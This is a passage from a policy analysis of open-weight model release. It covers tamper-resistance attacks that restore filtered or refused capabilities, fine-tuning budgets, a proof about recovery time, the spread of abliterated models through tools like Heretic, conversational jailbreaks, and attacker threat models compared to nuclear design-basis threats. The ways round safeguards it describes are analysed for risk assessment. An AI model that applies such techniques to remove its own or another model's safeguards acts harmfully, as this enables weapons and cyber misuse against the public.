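O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be the real obstacle. The attack took its scientific papers from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) datasets and tests, whose developers reported spending over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get significant expert input. At $20,000, the data would cost over 1,000 times as much as the attack's $18 of processor time.

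That estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The $200,000 covered chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, and it paid for 3,668 test questions that an attacker might not need. The biology papers were already in a public scientific database, so much of the money presumably went on selecting and checking material. On the other hand, the WMDP material is deliberately a harmless proxy, and finding or writing text that would teach a model something dangerous may take rarer expertise.

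In the pretraining experiments described earlier, the gains from repeating data dwindled after about sixteen passes. Sixteen passes over the WMDP papers would take about 80,000 steps and cost only about $140 in processor time. If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, extra passes would stop helping an attacker long before they became unaffordable.

O'Brien and colleagues say that how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to its effect in fine-tuning is not well understood. One of their own experiments shows how hard the effect of data quality is to measure. They trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make them harder to attack, but this often raised the models' scores on biology questions.

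False documents can't have taught the models the correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. An attacker using poor data might likewise produce a model that scores well but gives bad advice. If so, fine-tuning tests that rely on multiple-choice questions can make restoration look easier than it is, because scores can rise easily without the model becoming more useful to an attacker.

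A data cost of $20,000 may protect a model only until one group shares a useful dataset.

### Why steps are a poor unit

The amount of work in a step varies, first of all with the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update. In the 10,000-step attack, each batch held 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, for a total of up to about 33,000 tokens. When the same team originally trained the models, each step covered 4.2 million tokens. All 10,000 steps of the attack involved about as much text as 73 steps of the original training.

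An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* lists the largest settings used in ten earlier studies that tried to extract biological knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The studies include *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024).

The table below shows five of the ten, with *Deep Ignorance* itself for comparison. Multiplying steps by batch size gives the most examples an attack could have processed. This may overstate the real number, because a study's largest batch and longest run may come from different experiments. The last column gives the estimated cost of that much training on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at $2 an hour and 2,048 tokens per example. The bottom row uses the reported 305 million tokens instead.

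| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Most examples processed | Estimated processor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | $0.12 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | $0.35 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 | $0.74 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 | $7.50 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | $7.50 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 | $18 |

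Łucki and colleagues' attack used almost 190 times as many steps as Che and colleagues' but only about three times as many examples. It used six times as many steps as TAR's longest test but less than a twentieth as many examples. The attack on the filtered models used 20 times as many steps as TAR's but at most about two and a half times as many examples. Every attack in the table had a small budget by either measure.

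The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. For example, a model might have a single weight a, which starts at 0 and produces the unwanted behaviour perfectly at 1, with an error of ½(a − 1)². With learning rate η, each training step multiplies the distance between a and 1 by (1 − η). Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes 230 steps if η is 0.01, 22 steps if η is 0.1, and one step if η is 1.

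The defence is the same in all three cases. With real models, the learning rate can't be raised without limit, because large updates eventually damage the model. But a developer who tests only low rates may still report resistance that an attacker can get around by using a higher one.

The choice of attack also matters, because a step count for one attack doesn't limit what another can do in the same number of steps. In *TamperBench*, one type of fine-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, and other attacks were more harmful on the remaining seven. Some attacks use no fine-tuning steps. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks to raise harmful compliance by models protected with TAR or a similar defence from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

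Finally, the step count depends on what the tester accepts as success. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the requirement that a model keep its general abilities, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability needed to make its answers useful. A study that counts this as a successful attack will report fewer steps than one that requires the model to remain capable.

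Researchers and developers could make budgets easier to compare by reporting the number of tokens, batch size, model size, processor-hours, number of trials and data source. Most of this takes one line in a paper. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss reported extensive fine-tuning but not the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

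All the results so far come from trying attacks. A developer would much rather measure something about the finished model and prove that every attack must be slow. Rosati and colleagues prove that filtering doesn't guarantee this, because a model that contains no information about a subject may still need little training to learn it.

They begin with an exact definition of recovery time, which they call the hitting time. Let θ be the released weights, D the attacker's dataset and A a particular attack, including its learning rate and which weights it may change. If θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, then

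τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected error of θₜ on D is at most ε,

where ε is the level of error at which we count the capability as restored. If the attack never gets there, τ is infinite. For a whole family of attacks, the hitting time is that of the fastest one.

A certificate is a formula B that takes some measurement of the released model and returns a lower bound on the number of updates any attack in the family needs to succeed. Rosati and colleagues consider mutual information as the measurement, which is how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero if, for instance, the model's internal response to a question reveals nothing about the right answer.

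A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the input x is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the correct answer is x itself, and that the model outputs a × b × x. Now compare two versions the developer might release:

- With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1 and leaves b at 1. The model is now right every time.
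- With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0. Ordinary training now never changes anything, because the effect of adjusting either weight depends on the other, which is zero.

Neither version contains any information about the answer, so a certificate based only on information must give both the same guarantee. The version with b = 1 recovers in one update, so that guarantee can't be more than one update, which is useless.

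The argument also applies to perfect filtering. The developer could train other weights on safe data alone and leave a and b at their starting values. The released model would then contain no information about the excluded dataset, yet an attacker could still restore the capability in one step.

Recovery time thus depends on how well the arrangement of a model's weights suits further training, as well as on what the model has learned. Rosati and colleagues show that someone can often change this arrangement without changing any of the model's answers. In a small language model from which they had removed one ability, such a change cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though they report only one run of this comparison.

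The cheap improvement to the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, mentioned earlier, was a change of this kind. The released filtered model took a median of 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the unfiltered one took 125. Rearranging the filtered model's weights reduced its median to 125. An unfavourable rearrangement of the unfiltered model's weights raised its median to 225, making it slower than the filtered model even though it had seen all the biology text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once we account for such changes.

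The experiment doesn't fully support a conclusion that strong. It used three runs per setting and stopped after 293 updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates on much more text. The filtered model still did worse on new questions, but with so few runs, that gap could be noise or could reflect knowledge it still lacked. The experiment does show that a gap in step counts isn't a reliable measure of how much knowledge a filter removed.

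The proof is sound, but it rules out only a guarantee based on information alone, for every model in a class that includes the two-weight example. It doesn't show that real filtered models recover in one step, and Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can still be useful. A valid certificate would have to establish a limit on an attack's progress throughout its run, and they leave open how anyone could do that for a large model.

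The hitting time also excludes the work of obtaining the dataset D. A filtered model might need just a hundred updates on data that took a team of biologists a year to assemble. That model is barely resistant under the definition, although few attackers could afford to assemble the data.

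## What does misuse cost someone who need not do the restoring?

If a dataset takes a team of biologists a year to assemble, that hinders only people who have to assemble it themselves. A misuser may be able to download a model that someone else has already trained on it, or use another model that works just as well. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest way to get the capability, which may be far lower than the cost of restoring it.

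### The effective cost

A misuser's effective cost, E, is the smallest of five costs:

E = min(R, S, O, J, T)

- R is the cost of restoring the capability in the released model.
- S is the cost of getting a copy that someone else has restored.
- O is the cost of getting the same capability from another open-weight model.
- J is the cost of getting it from a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private), for instance by jailbreaking it.
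- T is the cost of training a new model.

Each figure includes the cost of running the model, and all the figures must be for the same level of capability. If an option isn't available, its cost is infinite. E covers only the AI's help, so a group like Aum Shinrikyo would still have to pay for laboratories and production.

The table gives an invented example, in which restoring a newly published model costs $200,000.

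| Way of getting the capability | Before release | After release | After someone shares a restored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore this model (R) | Not available | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Use someone else's restored copy (S) | Not available | Not available | $50 |
| Use another open-weight model (O) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Misuse a closed model (J) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
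| Train a new model (T) | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| **Effective cost (E)** | **$400,000** | **$200,000** | **$50** |

The release halves the effective cost, and the shared copy then cuts it to a four-thousandth of what it was. The safeguard is no weaker, since anyone starting from scratch would still have to spend $200,000. But a developer who approved the release because dangerous people had at most $100,000 would have been wrong about how long that protection would last.

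### The sharing argument

The fall from $200,000 to $50 depends on three premises:

1. At least one person or group restores the capability and shares the result.
2. Copying and running the restored model costs the next person very little.
3. Nobody can withdraw the copies.

If all three are true, the restoration cost protects the public only until the first copy appears.

The evidence for the first premise is very strong when the safeguard is refusal training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 producers published 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face. Most producers (61%) published only one. The totals are approximate, because an AI model classified the search results and nobody checked its classifications against human judgements.

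Removing refusals has also become much easier. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing, and a free tool called Heretic has automated it since late 2025. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the process can take just a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told the reporters that a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

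Modified versions can appear very soon after a release. The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp's *「誰でも入手できるAI」がサイバー攻撃を自律構築 Anthropicが「GLM-5.3」に警鐘* reports Anthropic's finding that third parties published versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened safeguards within days. One Hugging Face user in the 10a Labs survey modified models from 72 families in 79 days. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, claims in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He may be exaggerating, but a developer planning a prominent release should expect an abliterated version of it.

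Many people who do the restoring do not want to cause harm. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects to a few large companies deciding what AI models may say. Security researchers want models that will help them reproduce attacks.

Companies also pay for this work. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model made by the French company Mistral, and other users then repackaged that version 73 times. Neither company was restoring knowledge of weapons, but both cases show that companies can have a commercial reason to pay for such work and give away the result.

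### Restorers who keep their copies private

States and criminal groups have good reasons not to share a capability they restore. A government wouldn't want its rivals to have a cyber capability it restored, and a ransomware group gains nothing by equipping its competitors. If only groups like these can afford to restore a capability, the first premise may be false.

The chance that someone publishes the result of a restoration depends on how many groups can do the work and how willing each is to share. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 5% chance of publishing. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance that at least one publishes is about 14% for three groups and over 99.9% for 200. An expensive restoration therefore protects the public by reducing the number of groups that can do it and by leaving mostly those that prefer secrecy. But private copies can leak,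 so a developer can't treat the chance of sharing as zero.

The type of restoration matters too. In text models, almost all the sharing that researchers have documented involves removing refusals, which exposes what a model already knows. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious. It reports that the hacking tools and malware generators ran on existing uncensored models. Their makers supplied the harmful purpose through prompts and software, without training the models further.

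That count could have missed models with specialist weapons training, because the searches looked for uncensored models rather than models with restored biological knowledge. Still, someone who published such a model would invite a police investigation, and relatively few people would want to use it. The sharing argument is therefore much weaker against data filtering than against refusal training. The most likely exception may be accidental, as in METR's example of the biology start-up.

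Modified models can become widely used when demand is higher. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research identifying open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, so models with specialist training do sometimes spread.

Cyber operations may be moving the same way. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader advertises as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The model's creators claim it has produced working ransomware in tests. The advertising doesn't establish whether they taught the model anything new or only removed its refusals.

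### What a copy costs to use

Downloading modified models is free and common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That comes to about 179 million downloads. A small number of models account for much of the total, and even the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million. Newer models are also downloaded often. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* gives about 216,000 downloads for one modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. Download counts can include repeat and automated downloads, so they don't show how many people used a model, let alone how many misused it.

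Users have also made the files easier to run. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, about 2.4 for every original, in formats suited to consumer hardware. Most people who compress the models are not the ones who uncensor them, and only 24% of those who produce uncensored models also redistribute. A restorer can upload one large file and leave others to compress it to run on a laptop.

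The second premise holds less well for the largest models, which are harder to run. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, while the most capable open-weight models have hundreds of billions, too many for an ordinary user to run at home. But renting the eight H200s that can run a compressed copy of Inkling costs about $32 an hour, at the $4 each assumed earlier, which is cheap for someone planning a serious crime, though expensive for casual conversation.

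A misuser may not need to rent a server. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a modified GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers and is working on preventing violent uses, but it hasn't introduced robust identity checks. A hosted service does give investigators a company to question, which they wouldn't have with a private copy.

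Using these models can cost little. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) relays Anthropic's account of giving the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working attack on Google's Chrome browser. Building the attack took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at the developer's prices. Anthropic's own researchers supplied those 20 minutes, so a novice spending the same amount might not get the same result.

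### What hosts can remove

Nobody can delete copies that people have already downloaded, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice, but a hosting site can make a modified model harder to find. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code, although it isn't always clear whether the rules cover an uncensored model. According to Stokel-Walker, the site took down a GLM-5.3 derivative in early October 2026 that its creator had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator stayed up, though users have to accept conditions before downloading it.

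Repackaging is so concentrated that hosts could affect more of the supply by closing a few accounts than by pursuing a thousand small producers. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist in copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many.

Less convenient access would probably reduce casual misuse, because convenience seems to attract users. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic increased the supply of these models. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%.

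Removal therefore raises S for people who don't know where else to look, but does much less against a determined group. Removal may also become harder, since WXXI News reports that Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if hosts start taking down abliterated models. A developer could reasonably count takedowns as a way to reduce harm after release, but not assume that restored copies will disappear.

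### Marginal risk

The effective cost also depends on what was available before the release. Without the new model, a misuser would pay

E₀ = min(O, J, T).

The release lowers this cost by

max(0, E₀ − min(R, S)).

In the invented example, the release reduces the cost of misuse by $200,000 at first and by $399,950 once someone shares a restored copy. If a restored copy of an equally capable model had already been online and cost $60 to run, the release would save a misuser at most $10. The new model's marginal risk would then be tiny, even though the model itself would be just as dangerous.

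Withholding a model does little good if misusers can download an equivalent one. That is the reason to compare it with competing models, as Thinking Machines Lab did for Inkling. Tse and colleagues build this comparison into their framework, reserving the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the capabilities of the best closed models. They also observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

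In 2024, NTIA applied the same test to the whole field and stated that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet. It judged the marginal risk from open weights unclear, and called for research that compares modifying open models with jailbreaking future closed ones. That position was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a finding about 2024 models can't justify a release in 2026.

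The comparison has to include the cost of misusing each alternative, because two models with the same test score can have very different safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Z.AI, so independent replication would be valuable. If the result holds, J is much higher than the cost of misusing GLM-5.3, and the existence of an equally capable closed model is a poor reason to release an open one.

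Closed models are misused too. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could find and close those accounts because it hosts the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

When closed models gain a capability, it remains available only through companies that can monitor its use until open models catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025, including one by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, that put this lag at 6 to 12 months.

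US government testers have since measured a smaller gap. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber operations, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion for cyber operations. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks testing particular skills. The higher one comes from simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those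 tests.

According to AISI, one long attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model got less far on the main network, but a misuser might accept a weaker model that can make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude Opus.

These estimates probably overstate the lag a little, because AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, and a restorer might improve them with further training. AISI also warned that its results were not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

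An open model soon performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test. GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari. One benchmark can't establish that the two models are equal overall, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on having more than a few months before open models match a closed model's cyber capabilities. None of these figures measures the lag in biology.

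### Many small releases

Marginal comparison has a serious weakness when developers use it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Small steps can then add up to a large increase that nobody approved. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern in OpenAI's own gpt-oss study, and Tse and colleagues repeat it, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

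Suppose the best open-weight model scores c₀ on a test of dangerous capability, and developers may publish any model that beats the current best by no more than δ. After n releases, the best score could be as high as c₀ + nδ. If c₀ is 40 and δ is 3, the seventh release can reach 61. A fixed limit of 60 would have blocked that release, but a limit on the marginal increase allows it. Seven different companies might have made the releases, in which case none of them would be responsible for the total increase.

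The seventh developer could reply that a model scoring 58 is already online, so withholding one that scores 61 would achieve little. This is a good answer if the extra three points make no practical difference. But a small difference can matter a great deal near a threshold, such as the point where models go from never succeeding at a kind of task to sometimes succeeding. On a set of 100 difficult tasks that Anthropic used to test attacks on software, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none, and GLM-5.3, published two months later, succeeded at 4%.

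Delaying a release can be useful even when a rival will soon publish a similar model. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while Anthropic was restricting the model. If developers all excuse a release by predicting that someone else will go first, they can also make that prediction come true.

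Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them improves security. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, said in a joint letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, safeguards on advanced closed models blocked some of its work, so it used open-weight models instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

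Defenders do benefit, but whether that benefit offsets the growing total depends on how fast they can act. Tse and colleagues also argue that defences have to improve faster than open-weight capabilities do and faster than attackers gain access to them. That is more plausible for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, than for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

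Developers could also keep the comparison but stop moving the baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate release threshold. A stricter version would compare every new model with the best one available on a fixed date, so the seventh release in the example would count as an increase of 21 points instead of three. But a fixed baseline would eventually block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download.

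## Should the release line assume hobbyists, criminal groups or states?

Even a developer that compares its model with existing ones has to decide whose budget to assume. Hobbyists, criminal or terrorist groups, and states each have a plausible claim, and a rough formula shows what each claim depends on. Suppose a group has N members, which may be individuals, gangs or governments. A share w of them want to cause a particular kind of harm, and the model raises each one's chance of success from s₀ to s₁. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then

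N × w × (s₁ − s₀).

The chance s₁ assumes the most dangerous version of the model that the attacker can get, whoever restored it. Hobbyists have the highest N and, because they can do so little alone, often a large s₁ − s₀. Criminal and terrorist groups have a higher w. States can pay for the most thorough restoration, which raises s₁. Every number in this example is invented:

| Group | Members (N) | Share wanting to cause the harm (w) | Chance without the model (s₀) | Chance with it (s₁) | Extra attacks |
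|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.019 |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 500 | 1 in 50 | 1% | 5% | 0.4 |
| States | 20 | 1 in 10 | 60% | 65% | 0.1 |

If one hobbyist in 20,000 wanted to cause the harm, instead of one in a million, hobbyists would account for 0.95 extra attacks and move from last place to first. The ranking is very sensitive to w, and the evidence about w is thin. Bleek's history of Aum Shinrikyo counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread the type of biological weapon the cult wanted. The formula also treats all attacks as equally harmful, although a state's attack could be much worse than an individual's.

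### The case for hobbyists

The argument for assuming a hobbyist runs as follows:

1. One successful restorer can supply everyone else, so a safeguard has to survive every attempt.
2. Hobbyists make far more attempts than anyone else.
3. People with little training gain the most from a capable model, because they can do the least without one.
4. Therefore, a developer should publish a model only if nobody with a hobbyist's budget can make it dangerous in an untrained person's hands.

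Hobbyists are active. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Some models' safeguards can also be bypassed without changing the weights. Researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week manipulating Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 through conversation, and report that it then produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. These researchers are professionals, and CBS News doesn't report whether anyone checked that the information was accurate or hard to find elsewhere. But their method required no training hardware or dataset.

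Hobbyists who restore a model's harmful capabilities can equip people who want to cause harm, even though hardly any hobbyists want to do so themselves. Their good intentions offer more protection when the developer has filtered out hazardous knowledge, because few people would assemble hazardous biology data for fun.

A better objection is that a hobbyist's budget is the smallest of the three. A model could resist everyone with $1,000 but not a company with $100,000, and a hobbyist could then download the company's version. There is no good reply to this, so the argument supports only a minimum for B. That minimum is above zero for any model that a hobbyist can fine-tune.

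### The case for criminal and terrorist groups

Hobbyists rarely have both the wish to cause serious harm and the money to attempt it, but some criminal and terrorist groups do. If an attacker needs both to be dangerous, the developer should assume a small, competent team with up to about $1 million, the limit RAND sets for well-resourced groups of this kind.

A well-funded and competent non-state attacker combines features of two different kinds of group, and may never have existed in biology. Ransomware gangs have money and a motive for cyber operations, but little reason to start an epidemic. A terrorist group might want an epidemic, but Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and still couldn't make a working biological weapon.

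A defender of the assumption could reply that Aum failed at growing and spreading organisms, whereas restoring a model takes data and machine-learning skill. A future group might recruit people who have both. Publication is also permanent, so the developer has to consider groups that don't exist yet. The possibility of such a group is a reason for caution in biology. The argument is less speculative for cyber operations, because profitable criminal groups already break into computers.

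Another objection is that the police should deal with criminals. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code", and points out that earlier alarm in Washington about strong encryption and Bitcoin did not end in outright bans. Prosecution works best on people whom the police can reach and who fear prison, and much less well on a gang that a foreign government protects or someone who expects to die in the attack. It also usually comes after the harm, so relying on it is acceptable for most fraud but not for a pandemic.

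### The case for states

States have a different claim, which depends on a gap between what they can spend and what they can build:

1. States have the largest budgets and can employ specialists for years.
2. Many states nevertheless cannot train a model as capable as the best published ones.
3. A published model gives those states a starting point that their money would not otherwise have bought them soon.
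4. Some of them would restore its withheld capabilities and use them against other countries.
5. Therefore, a developer should assume a state's budget.

Critics can object that this would block nearly every capable model. Existing safeguards would not withstand a well-run project costing millions of dollars for long, so U(B) would be about as high as further training can make it.

That follows only if the developer combines a state's budget with a limit meant for novices. A government that already employs skilled intruders gains little from a model that can turn a beginner into a mediocre one. In the earlier hypothetical example, an attacker could raise the model's score to 45 with $1,000 and to 70 with $1 million. Suppose that a state could raise it to 75, that any score above 40 makes a novice dangerous, and that only a score above 80 would help a state's own operators. The model then passes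 the test for a state but fails the test for a hobbyist, so the test for the richest attacker isn't always the hardest to pass.

The state's restored copy could still leak, which would give a novice a model scoring 75. The developer can therefore test the two attackers separately only as long as that copy does not leak.

### Excluding states that can train or steal a comparable model

In testing OpenAI's gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who could not train a comparable model, which excluded the best-equipped attackers. The reasoning for such exclusions is that publishing the weights gives nothing new to a government that can already train or steal an equally capable model, so the developer can ignore that government.

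For some governments, including those of the United States and China, the release would save only money and perhaps months of work. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports a CAISI estimate that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 was closer still. A government whose companies are that close doesn't need to restore an American open-weight model to get a capable one.

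Money is a poor way to decide which other states belong in the group. North Korea's alleged annual cyber budget exceeds the estimated costs of training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But a training run also needs thousands of advanced chips and people who know how to use them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that even China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its domestic production is limited. If he is right, a small country under sanctions would have much more trouble getting enough chips.

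Stealing a model avoids the cost of training, though the thief still needs chips to run it. Theft also takes time, may fail and may provoke retaliation. Downloading an open-weight model avoids that delay and those risks, so the exclusion is sound only for states that could steal a comparable model reliably and soon.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a way to catch up that Amodei says takes much less computing than training from scratch. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The accusation comes from one side in a trade dispute. Even if it is true, Moonshot already has engineers and processors, so its success wouldn't show that a government without them could do the same.

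The exclusion fails for most governments, because they can't train a frontier model and only some could steal one. An article in Just Security on US export controls grants that such controls "may buy time and complicate an adversary's path to the frontier", but argues that they are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open-weight releases and fine-tuning communities. Publishing a model's weights shortens any delay the controls create.

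Some governments can't build their own model but can easily spend several million dollars restoring capabilities removed from an open-weight one. A new release adds little for them if GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 already offers the same capability. But a developer whose model would be clearly better than every existing open-weight model should assume this kind of attacker in cyber operations. The case for assuming one is weaker in biology, where governments can employ their own scientists.

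A developer may reasonably argue that resisting a foreign government is not its job. US nuclear regulators have accepted a version of that argument for almost sixty years.

### Nuclear plants and the design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plant operators to defend against a specified attacker, which it calls the design basis threat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* describes well-trained, dedicated people with military skills who are "willing to kill or be killed". They have inside help, silenced automatic weapons and explosives. They may attack as one group or several, by land or water, with vehicle bombs. The operator must also plan for a cyber attack.

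A separate rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts operators from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect the plant from "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the rule amid concern that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exemption for reactors licensed under a separate part of the regulations, so the exemption is still current.

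The NRC explained how the two rules fit together in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the assumed attacker after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The design basis threat is the largest that the NRC believes private guards can reasonably defend against. It specifies what attackers can do, regardless of their identity, sponsorship or nationality, so guards must be able to stop a small armed squad of the kind described, whoever sent it. For greater threats, the guards share responsibility with the armed forces, the police and other agencies, though the NRC still expects them to respond as well as they can.

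Some members of the public objected to this approach because they suspected that the NRC had assumed a weaker threat to save operators money. They argued that if private guards couldn't handle a realistic attack, the government should take over the plants' security. The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. It said it had limited the threat because private guards can't legally use the most powerful weapons, and that it could reasonably assume a stronger threat if guards gained better means of defence.

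The NRC also had trouble using a real attack to set the number of attackers. Several people wanted plants to prepare for 19, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC pointed out that one official US report listed four separate hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. It says these inconsistent counts were one part of a larger statistical analysis. The NRC keeps the number it chose in restricted documents, along with details of weapons.

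Developers could copy parts of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) approach. Describing an attacker by capability avoids arguments about whether a particular gang is a criminal group or an arm of a state. The NRC also publishes a general description of the threat, keeps sensitive details confidential, and has reviewed the threat with intelligence and police agencies since 1979. OpenAI also keeps its biology thresholds confidential, but it chose and applied them itself, whereas at a nuclear plant a regulator sets the threat and exercises with mock attackers test the guards.

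One NRC decision resembles an argument from restoration cost. The NRC exempted the Catawba nuclear plant from some of its usual rules against theft so that the plant could test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. Each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and the fuel was less than 6% plutonium. To make a weapon, a thief would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate extraction process. The NRC accepted the difficulty of processing the material as a reason for lighter protection. However, once one person has restored a model, others can use it without repeating the work, because the weights are easy to copy.

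The exclusion for enemy states applies less well to open-weight models. The government can send soldiers to defend a reactor, but it can't stop a foreign government from fine-tuning a model on its own servers. It can only protect the likely targets, for example by fixing vulnerable software or stockpiling medicines. The 1967 rule also spares reactor operators from resisting a military force they did nothing to create. A developer whose model gives a hostile state a new ability has a weaker claim to the same treatment.

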